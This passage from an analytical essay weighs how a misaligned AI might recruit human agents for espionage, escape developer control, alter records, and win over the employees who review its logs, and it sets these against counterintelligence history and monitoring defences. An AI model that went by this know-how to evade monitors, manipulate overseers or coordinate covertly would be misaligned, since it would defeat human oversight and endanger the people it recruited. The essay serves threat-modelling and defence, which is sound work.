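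Giving people short tasks would not lower an AI's overall risk of an arrest if that risk depended only on the total time worked. A yearly risk of 17 per cent per person is about 0.4 per cent a week. Ten sources working for a year each and 520 people working for a week each both add up to ten years of work, so in either case the AI would have a 16 per cent chance of getting through without an arrest. If one new worker in 1,000 also reported the offer, the chance with 520 people would fall to about 9 per cent. Short tasks would mainly limit what each arrested person could reveal, and that protection would be lost if the AI's records connected them all.

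People who don't know what they are doing can photograph a building or deliver a parcel, and they will seldom have anything to report. They can't easily copy their employer's secret files without realising it. As the tasks became stranger, some might also go to the police for fear of being held liable. An AI that needed only errands might therefore avoid most of the established detection routes, but to get secrets it would have to rely on the kind of people counterintelligence has caught through those routes before.

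The biggest disagreement is over who holds the logs and whether anybody reads them. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that government agencies continuously monitor the AI systems they use, as they already monitor employees. It adds that most existing rules on insiders refer to people and may not cover AI. Good monitoring could find an AI handler first and then the people working for it, whereas spy hunters have usually had to start with a source and work towards a handler they often never caught. But companies have missed a lot in their own systems. According to Redwood Research, the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had coordinated through improvised channels for several weeks.

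If an AI escaped its developer's control, there might be no central logs, and investigators would then have to rely on records from workers' phones, hiring websites and payment companies. Mulligan warns that such an AI might compromise phones and email, and recommends that the people responding use old-fashioned meetings and dead drops. An AI that could do this might also be able to alter some of the records investigators need, which would leave them more dependent on witnesses.

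Logs on a developer's own servers are safe only if the people who look after them are loyal. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that an AI with harmful goals would probably try to influence employees of the company that built it, and would probably succeed within a few years. It might use compromising information about them, or persuade them that it deserved its freedom. An employee who reviewed the logs would be an especially valuable recruit, as William Weisband was for Moscow because he worked beside the Americans reading its messages. One protection is to have someone in another office read the same logs. The FBI caught John Walker because its Norfolk office re-examined a report that the Boston office had dismissed.
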